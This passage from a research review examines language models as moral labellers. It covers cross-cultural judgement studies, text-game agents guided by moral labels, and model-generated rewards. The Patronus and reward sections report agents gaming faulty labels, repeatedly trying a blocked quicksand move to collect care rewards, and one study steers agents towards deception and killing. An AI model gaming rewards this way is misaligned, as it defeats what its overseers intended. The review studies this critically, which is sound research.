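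*Few-shot comparative regression* still uses numerical ratings but gives the model other replies to compare with. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, showed a model a question, all the possible replies and five similar questions whose replies already had scores. For each of six moral concerns, such as care or loyalty, the model wrote a reason and then scored every reply from 0 to 100. A formula picked the reply whose scores were closest to a specified target, such as high care and low authority.

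The method helped slightly. On 336 moral questions, Llama-3.2-3B picked the right reply 53.1% of the time when it scored each reply separately, 53.2% when it scored them together, and 55.1% when it also had the examples. Mistral-7B's results under the same three conditions were 54.6%, 55.8% and 56.2%. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Adams and colleagues measured only whether the final choice was correct, so the individual scores could have improved by more or less.

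Adding examples to the prompt seems to correct the level of a model's ratings better than their order. When Park and colleagues added three examples, the average error of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, fell from 1.48 points to 1.16, but the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose only from 55% to 57%. GPT-5.2's error grew slightly. The examples also need trustworthy ratings, so this method still requires people.

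Averaging several runs reduces random variation. The uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For the argument that ChatGPT 3.5 rated erratically, it would be 0.63 points after ten runs and 0.28 after 50. Averages can also break ties, since an act rated 3 in some runs and 4 in others ends up between the two. Adams and colleagues found that averaging scores over five runs improved their results. If the model may have reversed the scale in one run, the median is safer than the mean. For the coat, the median would have been about 3.8, compared with a mean of 3.04.

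Neither average removes an error that the model makes every time. GPT-4o-mini's rating of the shave was the mean of ten runs with a standard deviation of only 0.17, but it was still 4.3 points below people's rating.

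## Comparisons across languages and cultures

Many of the people whose ratings were the standard in these experiments lived in the United States or Britain. A model could match their ratings perfectly and still be wrong about what people in Jordan or China would say.

Researchers use "cultural bias" to describe several problems. A model's labels may fit one population better than another. They may change when the prompt is in a different language. Or the model may weigh moral concerns differently from people, for example by treating disloyalty as minor. These problems can occur separately. A model that labeled scenarios as Americans do, whatever the language, would be consistent across languages but would still fit Americans best. And a label that changes with the language isn't necessarily an error, since speakers of the two languages may judge the case differently.

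### The Indian check of ETHICS

The majority verdict of ten Indian workers matched 93.9% of the labels that Western workers had given to the short ETHICS scenarios. This is good evidence that many everyday judgements are widely shared, but weak evidence that the two populations have similar morals overall, because Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered out controversial scenarios. Topics that divide countries, such as abortion, often divide people within a country too, so the filtering probably removed many of the scenarios on which the two populations would have differed.

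The majority vote hides further differences. Suppose 95% of Americans call an action wrong but only 70% of Indians do. The majority of ten Indian workers would still match the American label about 90% of the time. The workers were also English speakers with accounts on an American website, so their views may be closer to Americans' than most Indians' views are.

The utilitarianism part of ETHICS has an explicit cultural viewpoint, since workers ranked situations from the perspective of a typical person from the United States.

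### Predicting survey answers from many countries

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries how justifiable they find divorce, bribery, homosexuality and political violence. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared the survey's results with the answers of 20 models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. For each of 55 countries and 19 topics, each model recalled the local norms, reasoned about whether the behaviour was acceptable there, and gave a score from −1 to 1. Claude 3 Opus's scores had the highest correlation with the national averages, at 0.90. Across all the models, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western regions.

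The correlation of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because it pools every combination of country and topic. People almost everywhere condemn terrorism more than divorce, so a model can do well just by ranking the topics. If differences between topics made up 80% of the variation, a program that gave every country the worldwide average for each topic would reach a correlation of about 0.89. Correlating the scores across countries, one topic at a time, would be a better test of cultural knowledge.

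The regional gap is more informative, but part of it could arise because national averages fall in a narrower range in regions where people condemn most of the listed acts.

The models' errors were largest on violence. They gave terrorism an average score of −0.91, close to the bottom of the scale, yet even the best group of models differed from the national averages by 0.37 on average. Most of the error must come from national averages being less severe than the models' scores. Mohammadi and colleagues counted missing answers as 0, the midpoint, which may have created some of this difference.

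*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates with questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would rate statements about the six concerns in the revised Moral Foundations Theory, and repeated each query ten times (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

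The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and queried the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality and covering 63 countries, produced the same pattern.

Part of this result may be due to people in some countries agreeing more readily with any statement in a questionnaire, which would raise their scores on every concern. A model that failed to reproduce this habit would appear to rate them as less moral. The habit would not explain why the errors differed between concerns, with purity and equality underestimated in most countries.

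Models also understate differences between countries, more on some subjects than on others. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that multilingual models' judgements of anti-civic conduct hardly varied between countries, while their judgements on personal and bioethical matters clustered around Western values. Their judgements on political violence were more dispersed.

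### Labelling moral foundations in Chinese

A model can predict national averages poorly and still label individual texts well. *Beyond English* (Cheng and Hale, 2026) tested how well models, mainly the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, identify which of the five moral foundations a Chinese text expresses. The table shows Llama's F1 scores on sentences from Chinese news sites, where random guessing would score 0.27.

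| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama, Chinese prompt | 0.42 |
| Translation into English, then Mformer | 0.47 |
| Llama, English prompt | 0.53 |
| Llama fine-tuned on English texts, English prompt | 0.65 |
| Llama fine-tuned on English texts and their Chinese translations, English prompt | 0.74 |

Translating the Chinese texts into English for an English classifier worked badly, partly because idioms and political euphemisms lost their meaning. Translating the English training data into Chinese worked much better and required no new Chinese labels.

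The test was easier than ordinary labelling because every text had moral content and a prediction counted as correct if any of the model's labels matched. The advantage of English prompts may not extend to larger models. Llama 3.1 70B did better with a Chinese prompt (0.60) than an English one (0.51). AMALIA-9B, the model in the Portuguese audit, also did better with instructions in the language of the texts.

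Even the best version of the small model scored only 0.43 for sanctity and 0.42 for authority, compared with 0.85 for care and 0.79 for fairness. In a sample of errors, Cheng and Hale found that Chinese annotators tended to label filial piety, the duty to respect and look after one's elders, as authority, while models often labelled it only as care. Annotators also tended to label passages about the government as loyalty, where models chose authority or fairness.

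Some of these errors may come from the labels. The news collection originally used categories based on China's official "core socialist values", and five native speakers converted those categories into moral foundations. The same model scored 0.76 for authority on 1,453 scenarios that Chinese speakers had written to illustrate particular foundations, so it could evidently recognise authority in Chinese when the writer meant to express it.

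### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives an example in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the story in English but sided with them when it judged the Chinese translation. The change could come from how the model reads the Chinese story or from how it reasons in Chinese, and a test that switches the story's language and the reasoning language together can't separate the two.

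Li and colleagues therefore paired English and Chinese versions of each story with instructions to reason in either language, which gave four conditions. The stories were 847 posts from the Reddit forum that ETHICS used and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged whether the narrator was in the wrong.

Switching the language a model reasoned in changed the share of narrators it blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points for the Reddit stories and 6.9 for the Chinese ones. Switching the language of the story changed that share by 3.5 and 3.3 points, respectively. Models were usually more lenient in Chinese.

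This two-to-one ratio applies to the overall rate of blame, not to the number of labels that changed. If 10% of verdicts flip towards blame and 10% flip away from it, the rate of blame stays the same although 20% of the labels are different. On the Reddit stories, changing the story's language and changing the reasoning language flipped roughly equal numbers of verdicts for every model. On the Chinese stories, changing the story's language flipped clearly more verdicts for four of the nine models. Flips caused by the story's language must therefore have largely cancelled out, whereas those caused by the reasoning language were more often towards leniency. Both matter about equally to someone who needs correct labels on individual scenarios.

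Each model changed between 16% and 37% of its verdicts in the collection where it changed more. Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, at a temperature of zero, so these figures include any variation that would have occurred between identical runs.

The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to play a role. In a small follow-up on 30 stories, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. The flip rate fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. The last two drops amount to about one verdict each. The added instruction did not remove the effect, and the test was too small to measure how much it helped.

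Aksoy (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4o-mini, a moral-foundations questionnaire in eight languages. According to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the models' profiles depended on the language. That paper also describes an experiment by Nair and colleagues in which models categorised the same helping scenarios differently across ten languages.

### How well models agree on the moral concerns in a story

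Li and colleagues also tested whether models had different priorities in Chinese or only judged less harshly. They had five models score each story from −2 to 2 on six moral concerns, took the median, and calculated how strongly each concern predicted a verdict of blame. The ranking of the concerns was similar in all four conditions (average rank correlation 0.88), so the researchers concluded that models applied the same priorities more leniently.

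This conclusion depends on the quality of the scores. Two bilingual members of the team scored 40 cases, deliberately including many hard ones. The table compares agreement among the models on all the stories with agreement on those 40 cases. *Weighted kappa* penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Concern | Among the five models (alpha) | Between the two people (weighted kappa) | Between people and the models' median (weighted kappa) |
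|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Proportionality | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Loyalty | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The models agreed most about care and least about purity. Li and colleagues stress that people and models were within one point of each other on 78% to 93% of cases, depending on the concern, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale. For proportionality, they were within one point on 83% of cases but agreed no more than chance would predict. The scores for care seem usable, but claims about how language affects the other concerns are much less secure.

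### Models' own weighting of moral concerns

Models may also have moral profiles of their own. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 116 short vignettes that a nationally representative sample of Americans had rated for a study published in 2015. The scale ran from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

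On average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. If a researcher counts every act rated 2 or more as immoral, a model that follows this pattern will label fewer disloyal acts immoral than Americans would.

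Kirgis also claims that models move further from the human baseline as they become more capable, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a plot made with principal component analysis, which compresses many ratings into a few combinations that capture most of the variation. The plot shows only two of these combinations, and larger and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally lie further from the human point. Two models can be far apart on such a plot but rate most vignettes similarly, or the reverse. Kirgis didn't test the trend statistically or measure capability directly, and had only two to six models from each company. Newer models also differ from older ones in how they were trained, so capability might not be the cause. Kirgis calls the results provocative but preliminary.

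Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. *AI Psychometrics* found that older models emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did.

The results may conflict partly because the two studies used different kinds of test. *AI Psychometrics* used a questionnaire about general moral beliefs, while Kirgis asked models to rate particular acts described in vignettes. Kirgis notes that an earlier study gave models both kinds of test and found significant inconsistencies between their answers. The vignettes are the better guide to labelling, because rating an act is much closer to that task than endorsing a principle.

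### Asking the model to answer as someone from another culture

The usual remedy for cultural bias is *persona prompting*, telling the model to answer as a member of a given group. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared this with other ways of mentioning a country in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries.

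The researchers measured the distance between a model's answer and the distribution of people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If 60% of people in a country answer yes and 40% answer no, the distance is 0.4 for a model that answers yes and 0.6 for one that answers no. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance, compared with the model's answer to the plain question in English. Negative numbers mean the model's answers moved further from people's.

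| Model | Question in the local language only | "I am from …" | "Answer as if you are from …" | "How do you think someone from … would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Persona prompts helped every model, but only slightly relative to the starting distances of 0.31 to 0.37. Asking for a prediction worked better for three of the four models. Translating the question barely helped on its own, and it made Qwen's answers noticeably worse. Gemini's best score needs some caution because the prompt that produced it yielded usable answers to only 79% of the questions.

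Not all of the remaining distance is error, since no single answer can match a divided population. The prediction prompt may also have been weaker than it could have been, because it ended, like all the others, by telling an unsure model to pick the option closest to "your view". That conflicts with a request to predict someone else's view.

The gains were largest for countries that differ sharply from the English-speaking ones. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4 improved by an average of 0.114 for the three Arabic-speaking countries but only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Religion was the easiest subject for all four models. Trust in institutions was among the hardest, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. This pattern suggests that the models broadly apply a rough generalization about each country. Wedgwood and colleagues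 cite earlier research which found that such prompts can produce stereotyped justifications.

These results are compatible with the errors that Zewail and colleagues found, even though they too asked models to predict how people would answer. A prediction can be closer to a country's views than the model's default answer and still be far from them. Münker (2025) concludes in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* that prompting alone cannot capture culturally specific moral intuitions. Giving models more personal details may not help either, since Russo and colleagues found no benefit from specifying an age and a gender when models judged everyday dilemmas.

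All the evidence in favour of country prompts comes from survey questions, so it doesn't show whether they improve labels for described actions. A researcher would need some labels from Jordanians, for example, to test whether a country prompt makes a model label scenarios more as Jordanians would. A model built for the region is not a dependable substitute. With the prediction prompt, Jais, an Arabic model with 8 billion parameters, moved slightly away from the answers of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while all four larger models moved towards them. Airavata, a Hindi model, roughly equalled Claude on India but improved only a third as much as GPT-5.4. Both are small models, so these results don't show how regional training would affect a large one.

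## Text-game agents guided by moral labels

Moral labels can also guide an artificial agent, whose behaviour then provides another test of the labels. Most of these experiments use the 25 Jiminy Cricket games, in which students marked the lines of code where something good or bad happens. The games are suitable because their scoring often ignores morality. For example, killing a lizard earns three points, while searching some leaves costs ten, the same penalty as torturing a princess. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the point-earning actions in expert walkthroughs were immoral, so an agent that learns only from the score can learn to act immorally.

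### How a label changes an agent's choice

The agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case the game's points. At each turn, a small language model suggests commands that a player might type. The model is a version of GPT-2 trained on transcripts of people playing other text games. A second network estimates a *Q-value* for each command, written Q(c, a). This is the number of points the agent can expect from now on if it takes action *a* in context *c*, with later points counting for less. After each turn, the agent adds the points it just earned to the discounted best Q-value now available, then adjusts the network to move its earlier estimate closer to that sum.

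The agent favours commands with high Q-values but sometimes tries others. The probability that it chooses command aᵢ is

P(aᵢ) = exp Q(c, aᵢ) / [exp Q(c, a₁) + exp Q(c, a₂) + …].

*Policy shaping* lowers the Q-values of commands that look immoral before the agent chooses. For this, Hendrycks and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the everyday scenarios in ETHICS. They turned each command into a short sentence, such as "I take watch.", and the classifier returned an immorality score f(a) between 0 and 1. The adjusted value is

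Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ if f(a) > τ, and Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise.

They set the penalty γ to 10 and the threshold τ to 0.39.

Suppose an agent finds its boss dead in the office and can either take the boss's watch, with a Q-value of 3, or call the police, with a Q-value of 2. Without guidance, it takes the watch with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%. If the classifier gives taking the watch a score of 0.6, that command's Q-value drops by 10, to −7, and the probability becomes e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + e²), or about 1 in 8,000. But if the classifier also flags calling the police, both values drop by 10 and the probability returns to 73%, because it depends only on the difference between them. So the penalty works only when the classifier leaves at least one suggested command unflagged.

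The classifier receives the command without its context, so it has no information about who owns the watch or what will happen next. Kirsten Timmerman (2023), in *Optimising a Pluralist Definition of Morality for AI Agents in Text-based Games*, gives the example of lighting candles with a match. The game's annotators marked this as bad because the room then explodes and kills the player.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the threshold so that the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of the innocent commands suggested along the expert walkthroughs. Its AUROC for separating immoral from innocent commands there was 72.5%, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores of innocent and immoral commands followed bell curves of the same width, the classifier would catch only about a third of the immoral ones at this threshold.

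### The 2021 results

The researchers trained agents from five starting points in each of the 25 games. To measure immorality, they scored each harm to others from 1 to 3 by severity and added up the scores over an episode of up to 100 actions.

| Source of labels | How the agent used them | Immorality per episode | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Classifier | Penalty on Q-values, using raw scores | 2.42 | 3.08 |
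| Classifier | Penalty on the reward | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Classifier | Penalty on Q-values above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Human labels | Penalty on the reward | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Human labels | Penalty on Q-values | 0.13 | 3.52 |

Thresholded policy shaping with the classifier reduced immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. Hendrycks and colleagues also give 64% in their text, which does not match these numbers. They may have divided the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives 65%. They also report lower immorality in 23 of the 25 games, but their game-by-game results show 22.

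Two games account for about half of the average drop in immorality. In *Starcross*, immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47, and in *Moonmist* from 9.31 to 2.70. Across the other 23 games, the average fell from 2.53 to 1.88, or 26%. The unguided agent made no progress in *Starcross*, so its high immorality score there may come from repeating a few harmful actions.

The human labels almost eliminated immorality. This is unsurprising, since the same labels determined the score, but it shows that the penalty works when the labels are right. Most of the gap between 1.90 and 0.13 must therefore come from the errors of the classifier, which achieved about 41% of the reduction that the human labels did.

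Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that policy shaping does not reduce performance. But their agents completed less than 4% of the games, so this result covers only the small part of each game they could play. The expert walkthroughs complete the games with an average immorality of 14.12. Some of that harm may be necessary to solve later puzzles, in which case an agent that refused to do it would get stuck.

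### Thresholds, rewards and later consequences

Using the classifier's raw scores gave worse results on both measures. In this version, the agent subtracts 10 × f(a) from every Q-value, so small classifier errors affect innocent commands too. Suppose two innocent commands have Q-values of 3 and 2, and the classifier scores them 0.30 and 0.05. The adjusted values are 0 and 1.5, and the probability of choosing the more useful command falls from 73% to 18%. A threshold of 0.39 would leave both Q-values unchanged. Raw scores also penalize borderline commands less, since a command scored at 0.4 loses only 4 points instead of 10.

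*Reward shaping* changes what the agent learns from, not its choices directly. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward after each action labelled immoral. The agent has to commit harmful acts before it can learn to avoid them, and the penalty may be too small to matter, since killing the lizard would still earn 2.5 points. With human labels, immorality was 1.26 under reward shaping and 0.13 under policy shaping. However, the penalty was 0.5 for reward shaping and 10 for policy shaping, so this is a poor test of which method is better in principle.

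An advantage of reward shaping is that the label can take account of what actually happened. Q-learning also passes the penalty back to earlier steps, so the agent can learn to avoid a harmless-looking action that leads to harm. Policy shaping judges each command separately. In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) criticise this as short-sighted, because a fixed penalty can rule out a minor wrong that would prevent worse ones. For example, it might stop the agent from speaking rudely to someone to save a life.

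Their alternative trains another network, M, to predict the total immorality that will follow from an action. During training, a weight λ determines how much this prediction counts against the action. The weight adjusts itself by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(M − β)),

where β is the level of immorality that the researchers allow and α controls the speed of adjustment. If predicted immorality is above β, the weight rises, and if it is below β, the weight falls.

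Li and colleagues compared starting weights of 5 and 10 on three games, with three runs each. The starting weight affected immorality less than it did with a fixed penalty, so their method needs less careful tuning. They did not set out to show which method produces better behaviour. The network learns from the games' human labels, so the method would need another source of labels in settings without them.

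### GALAD

In 2022, Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced an agent called GALAD that drew on Delphi's moral judgements. Delphi was too large and slow to consult at every turn, so they used it before play began to train the model that suggests commands.

The training data consisted of about 690,000 examples, each pairing a game context with a command. Delphi estimated the probability that each command was bad in its context, and the researchers multiplied the usual training loss by 1 minus that probability. A command with a 90% estimated probability of being bad therefore counted a tenth as much as one with a probability of zero. The resulting model was about a hundredth of Delphi's size and suggested harmful commands less often, without using Delphi during play.

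The table shows averages over five runs of each game. The harm scores do not account for severity and include harm to the player, so they are not comparable with the 2021 figures.

| Agent | Harm score | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 policy shaping | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| 2021 policy shaping, with GALAD's training texts | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| GALAD with a penalty on Q-values | 1.33 | 3.54 |
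| GALAD with a penalty on the reward | 1.53 | 2.45 |
| GALAD trained to favour bad commands | 2.20 | 3.49 |
| GALAD with a penalty based on human labels | 0.45 | 3.52 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% and completed 4% more of the games than the next best agents. The 25% matches the fall in harm per percentage point of the game completed, from 0.44 to 0.33. The harm score fell by only 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. Better evidence of Delphi's contribution comes from comparing GALAD with a version of the 2021 agent whose command generator was retrained on the same texts as GALAD's. Retraining made the 2021 agent much more harmful, and GALAD's harm score was 42% lower than that of the retrained version.

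Adding a penalty during play did not help further, and the penalty on the reward reduced progress considerably. The researchers suggest that such penalties make learning noisier because the agent must pursue two goals at once. The penalty based on human labels reduced harm to 0.45, so GALAD's generator still suggested many harmful commands that a better judge would have caught. The moral standard also becomes part of the generator, so changing it requires retraining the generator, whereas a user of policy shaping can replace the classifier.

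### What guidance costs a better player

Later experiments with more capable agents showed a clearer drawback. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player chooses actions from a list. Its labels cover offences such as deception, stealing and killing. The researchers trained agents to earn as many points as possible in ten of the games, then steered them without further training.

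They trained a separate classifier for each offence, with an average accuracy of 88.8%. The steered agent chose each action with probability

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a),

where P_classifier favours actions that seem free of the offence. At α = 0 the trained agent decides alone, and at α = 1 the classifier does.

| Agent | Points earned (% of maximum) | Violations (random choices = 100) |
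|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Policy shaping during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Policy shaping during training cut violations by 35% and points by only 7%. Steering at α = 0.5 cut violations slightly more but lost nearly half the points. Mujtaba and colleagues say their method outperforms the earlier one in ethical behaviour, but an agent that chose at random committed no more violations than the one steered at α = 0.5. Much of the reduction in total violations may therefore come from playing badly.

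The totals understate what the classifiers can do, because each steered agent avoided only one kind of offence. When a classifier had full control, an agent steered against killing killed about half as often as one choosing at random, and an agent steered against deception deceived 65% as often. But agents that avoided killing tended to deceive and spy more. The researchers think this is because the games often offer a lesser wrong as the alternative to a greater one. A total that counts every violation equally would not show that improvement.

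The method can also steer agents towards violations. When the researchers did this to agents that had learned under policy shaping, deception and killing rose almost to the levels of the agent trained only for points. The classifiers therefore provide control over an agent's behaviour, but whether that control reduces harm depends on the target chosen.

### How MFT Patronus labelled the games

A single immorality score cannot express a preference for one moral value over another, such as fairness over loyalty. Timmerman tried to give agents such preferences using moral foundations, but the available classifiers missed nearly all morally relevant game commands. Of the 465 morally relevant actions in the expert walkthroughs, a classifier trained on tweets detected one and a scored word list detected ten. Five students therefore labelled the actions in one game, *Suspect*, by hand.

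In these experiments, virtuous labels raised an action's Q-value. One agent, guided only by care labels, repeatedly danced with another character because the students had labelled dancing as care. Timmerman ran each experiment only once, and this agent always took the highest-valued command, which makes such loops more likely. Still, the dancing shows that an agent can collect moral labels without doing anything particularly moral.

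Sagar tried a language model as the labeller in *Patronus*, a 2026 master's thesis at TU Delft. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, labelled the states that the students had marked in five Jiminy Cricket games. For each state, it received the nearby game text and a human description, then rated each of the five foundations −1 for the vice, 1 for the virtue or 0 for neither. This format cannot record that an action, such as injuring a guard to free a prisoner, involves both care and harm.

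Sagar ran the labelling three times and took the majority answer. Average agreement between runs, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.85 for harm to 0.995 for sanctity. Harm was the most common label, with 487 of the 767 assigned, and sanctity was the rarest, with one. AC1 tends to be high for rare labels, and the prompt's instruction to answer 0 when uncertain probably raised it further.

Sagar also reviewed 150 randomly chosen judgements, fully agreeing with 106 (70.7%), slightly disagreeing with 15 (10.0%) and finding 29 (19.3%) entirely wrong. Sagar was the only reviewer, and rated the model's answers instead of labelling the states independently. People often accept a plausible answer they would not have given themselves, so the true error rate could be higher.

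Some of the errors followed a pattern:

- Qwen sometimes labelled damage to animals or objects as harm and sometimes ignored it.
- When guards injured the player, it recorded respect for authority, although the player had not chosen to submit.
- In *Enchanter*, it labelled safety warnings as care. If the player tries to enter a dangerous area, the game blocks the move and warns of, for example, quicksand. The game is being careful here, while the player is being reckless.

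### How the labels affected the agents

Patronus adjusts each Q-value by the formula

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ),

where the sum runs over the five foundations, γ is again 10, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.2, one vice lowers the Q-value by 2 and one virtue raises it by 2.

This makes the penalty much weaker than in 2021. If taking the boss's watch is labeled as cheating, its Q-value falls from 3 to 1, and the agent still takes the watch 27% of the time. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so a murder and a bruise receive the same penalty if each is labeled only as harm.

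The reward for virtue made the *Enchanter* error so damaging. If walking towards the quicksand has a Q-value of 1 and a useful command has a Q-value of 2, the care label raises the first value to 3 and the probability of walking towards the quicksand from 27% to 73%. Because the game blocks the move, the agent can try it again on the next turn and receive the label again.

Sagar compared Patronus with an unguided agent and with the 2021 classifier. The vice and virtue scores are the number of labels of each kind that an agent collected per percentage point of the game it completed.

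| Agent | Game completed (%) | Virtue | Vice | Vice without *Enchanter* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 6.55 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2021 classifier | 5.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Patronus, equal weights | 6.29 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Across all five games, Patronus seems to make agents both less harmful and more virtuous. The gain in virtue disappears when *Enchanter*, where every agent's virtue is close to zero, is excluded, but vice is still about two-thirds lower than for the unguided agent.

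Sagar also gave agents the average moral priorities of American liberals, moderates and conservatives, taken from questionnaire data. The moderate agent had the best balance of virtue over vice, but it also exploited the *Enchanter* labels the most. Its total for care was 2.65 with that game and 0.0025 without it, so the ranking of the three profiles by moral balance is meaningless.

The liberal profile gives care the most weight, and its agent collected the fewest harm labels, at 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the moderate agent and 0.88 for the conservative one. The cheating labels did not follow the profiles' weights. The liberal and conservative agents collected 0.16 each and the moderate agent 0.14, which Sagar attributes to chance differences in how the agents explored. The differences in harm labels are not much larger, so they could also be due to chance.

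There were few faulty labels. *Enchanter* contains only about 19 care labels, judging by the published percentages, yet they produced nearly all the virtue that the agents collected. An accuracy figure counts every labelling error equally, even though an agent seeks out the errors that increase its reward. Sagar found this error by reading the agents' logs after a sudden jump in care. It is useful to check the labels that a trained agent collects most often as well as a random sample.

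Sagar treats the fall in vice with too little caution, because Qwen's labels both guided the agents and scored them. If the labels miss 20 of 100 harmful states, an agent that avoids the other 80 will get a perfect score even if it visits those 20. Scoring the agents with the students' original labels, which cover the same games, would be a fairer test.

The comparison with the 2021 classifier is also uneven. Patronus looks up the label of the state that each command leads to, whereas the classifier predicts from the command's wording. In 2021, the classifier reduced immorality in these five games by only 16%, according to the human labels. A better comparison would be with an agent that looks up the students' good-or-bad labels in the same way. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show whether dividing morality into five foundations improved the agents' behaviour.

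Sagar suggests using a larger model, adding solved examples to the prompt and having people correct the labels. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues also consider language models' moral awareness problematic across contexts and propose human guidance. A stronger model would probably make fewer of Qwen's mistakes. The *Enchanter* case suggests that people should concentrate on labels that raise an action's value, since an agent has a reason to repeat those actions.

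## Language models as the source and justification of rewards

The agents in the text games mostly relied on labels or classifiers that researchers prepared before play began. A language model can instead judge whatever an agent does, and a program can turn each judgement into a reward. Designers then don't have to foresee every situation, but they need a reason to trust the rewards.

A reward from a language model can be justified on the ground that people would reach the same verdict, or that the model gives a reason someone can check. Checkable reasons matter because a model can match people's verdicts by reacting to surface cues. If it penalises a delivery robot for pushing past someone on a narrow bridge only because of the word "pushing", it will also penalise the robot for pushing a door open. During training, an agent encounters many such situations that nobody has checked, and agents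 seek out errors that increase their reward, as one did with the mistaken care labels in *Enchanter*.

### Scoring actions directly

In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate events from −10 (most undesired) to 10 (most desired). An agent moving around a small grid received the rating as a reward whenever it caused the event, and earned 100 for reaching the exit with a key. When a vase stood on the shortest path, an ordinary learning agent hit it 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the agent with GPT-3.5's ratings never hit it.

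In another grid, one route to the exit involved killing a person and the other involved breaking ten vases. GPT-3.5 rated the killing −10 and each broken vase −3, so the ten vases totaled −30. This happened largely because no event can score below −10, which means that even four broken vases outweigh a death. To correct this, Wang showed GPT-3.5 everything that had happened on two past routes, asked which outcome was better, and slightly raised the Q-values along the preferred route. The agent eventually stopped killing the person.

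Wang also asked 15 people to rate the five events used in the experiments. GPT-3.5's ratings fell within the range of theirs except for eating in public, where GPT-3.5's rating was based on a restaurant and some people pictured public transport. This small check covers events one at a time, so it would not have caught the problem with the ten vases, since −3 and −10 can both look reasonable alone. The prompt also called for reasoning, but the agent received only the number, so a bad reason behind an acceptable rating would have had no visible effect. Ratings can also vary between runs, which would change the reward for the same event.

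*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a yes-or-no judgment instead of a rating scale. The model in training also judges whether its answer meets the ethical criteria supplied with each question, and a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". If the natural logarithm of the ratio of "yes" to "no" is at least 1, which means "yes" has a probability of about 73% or more, the answer earns 2.5 points. If it is −0.5 or less, the answer loses 1 point, and anything in between loses half a point.

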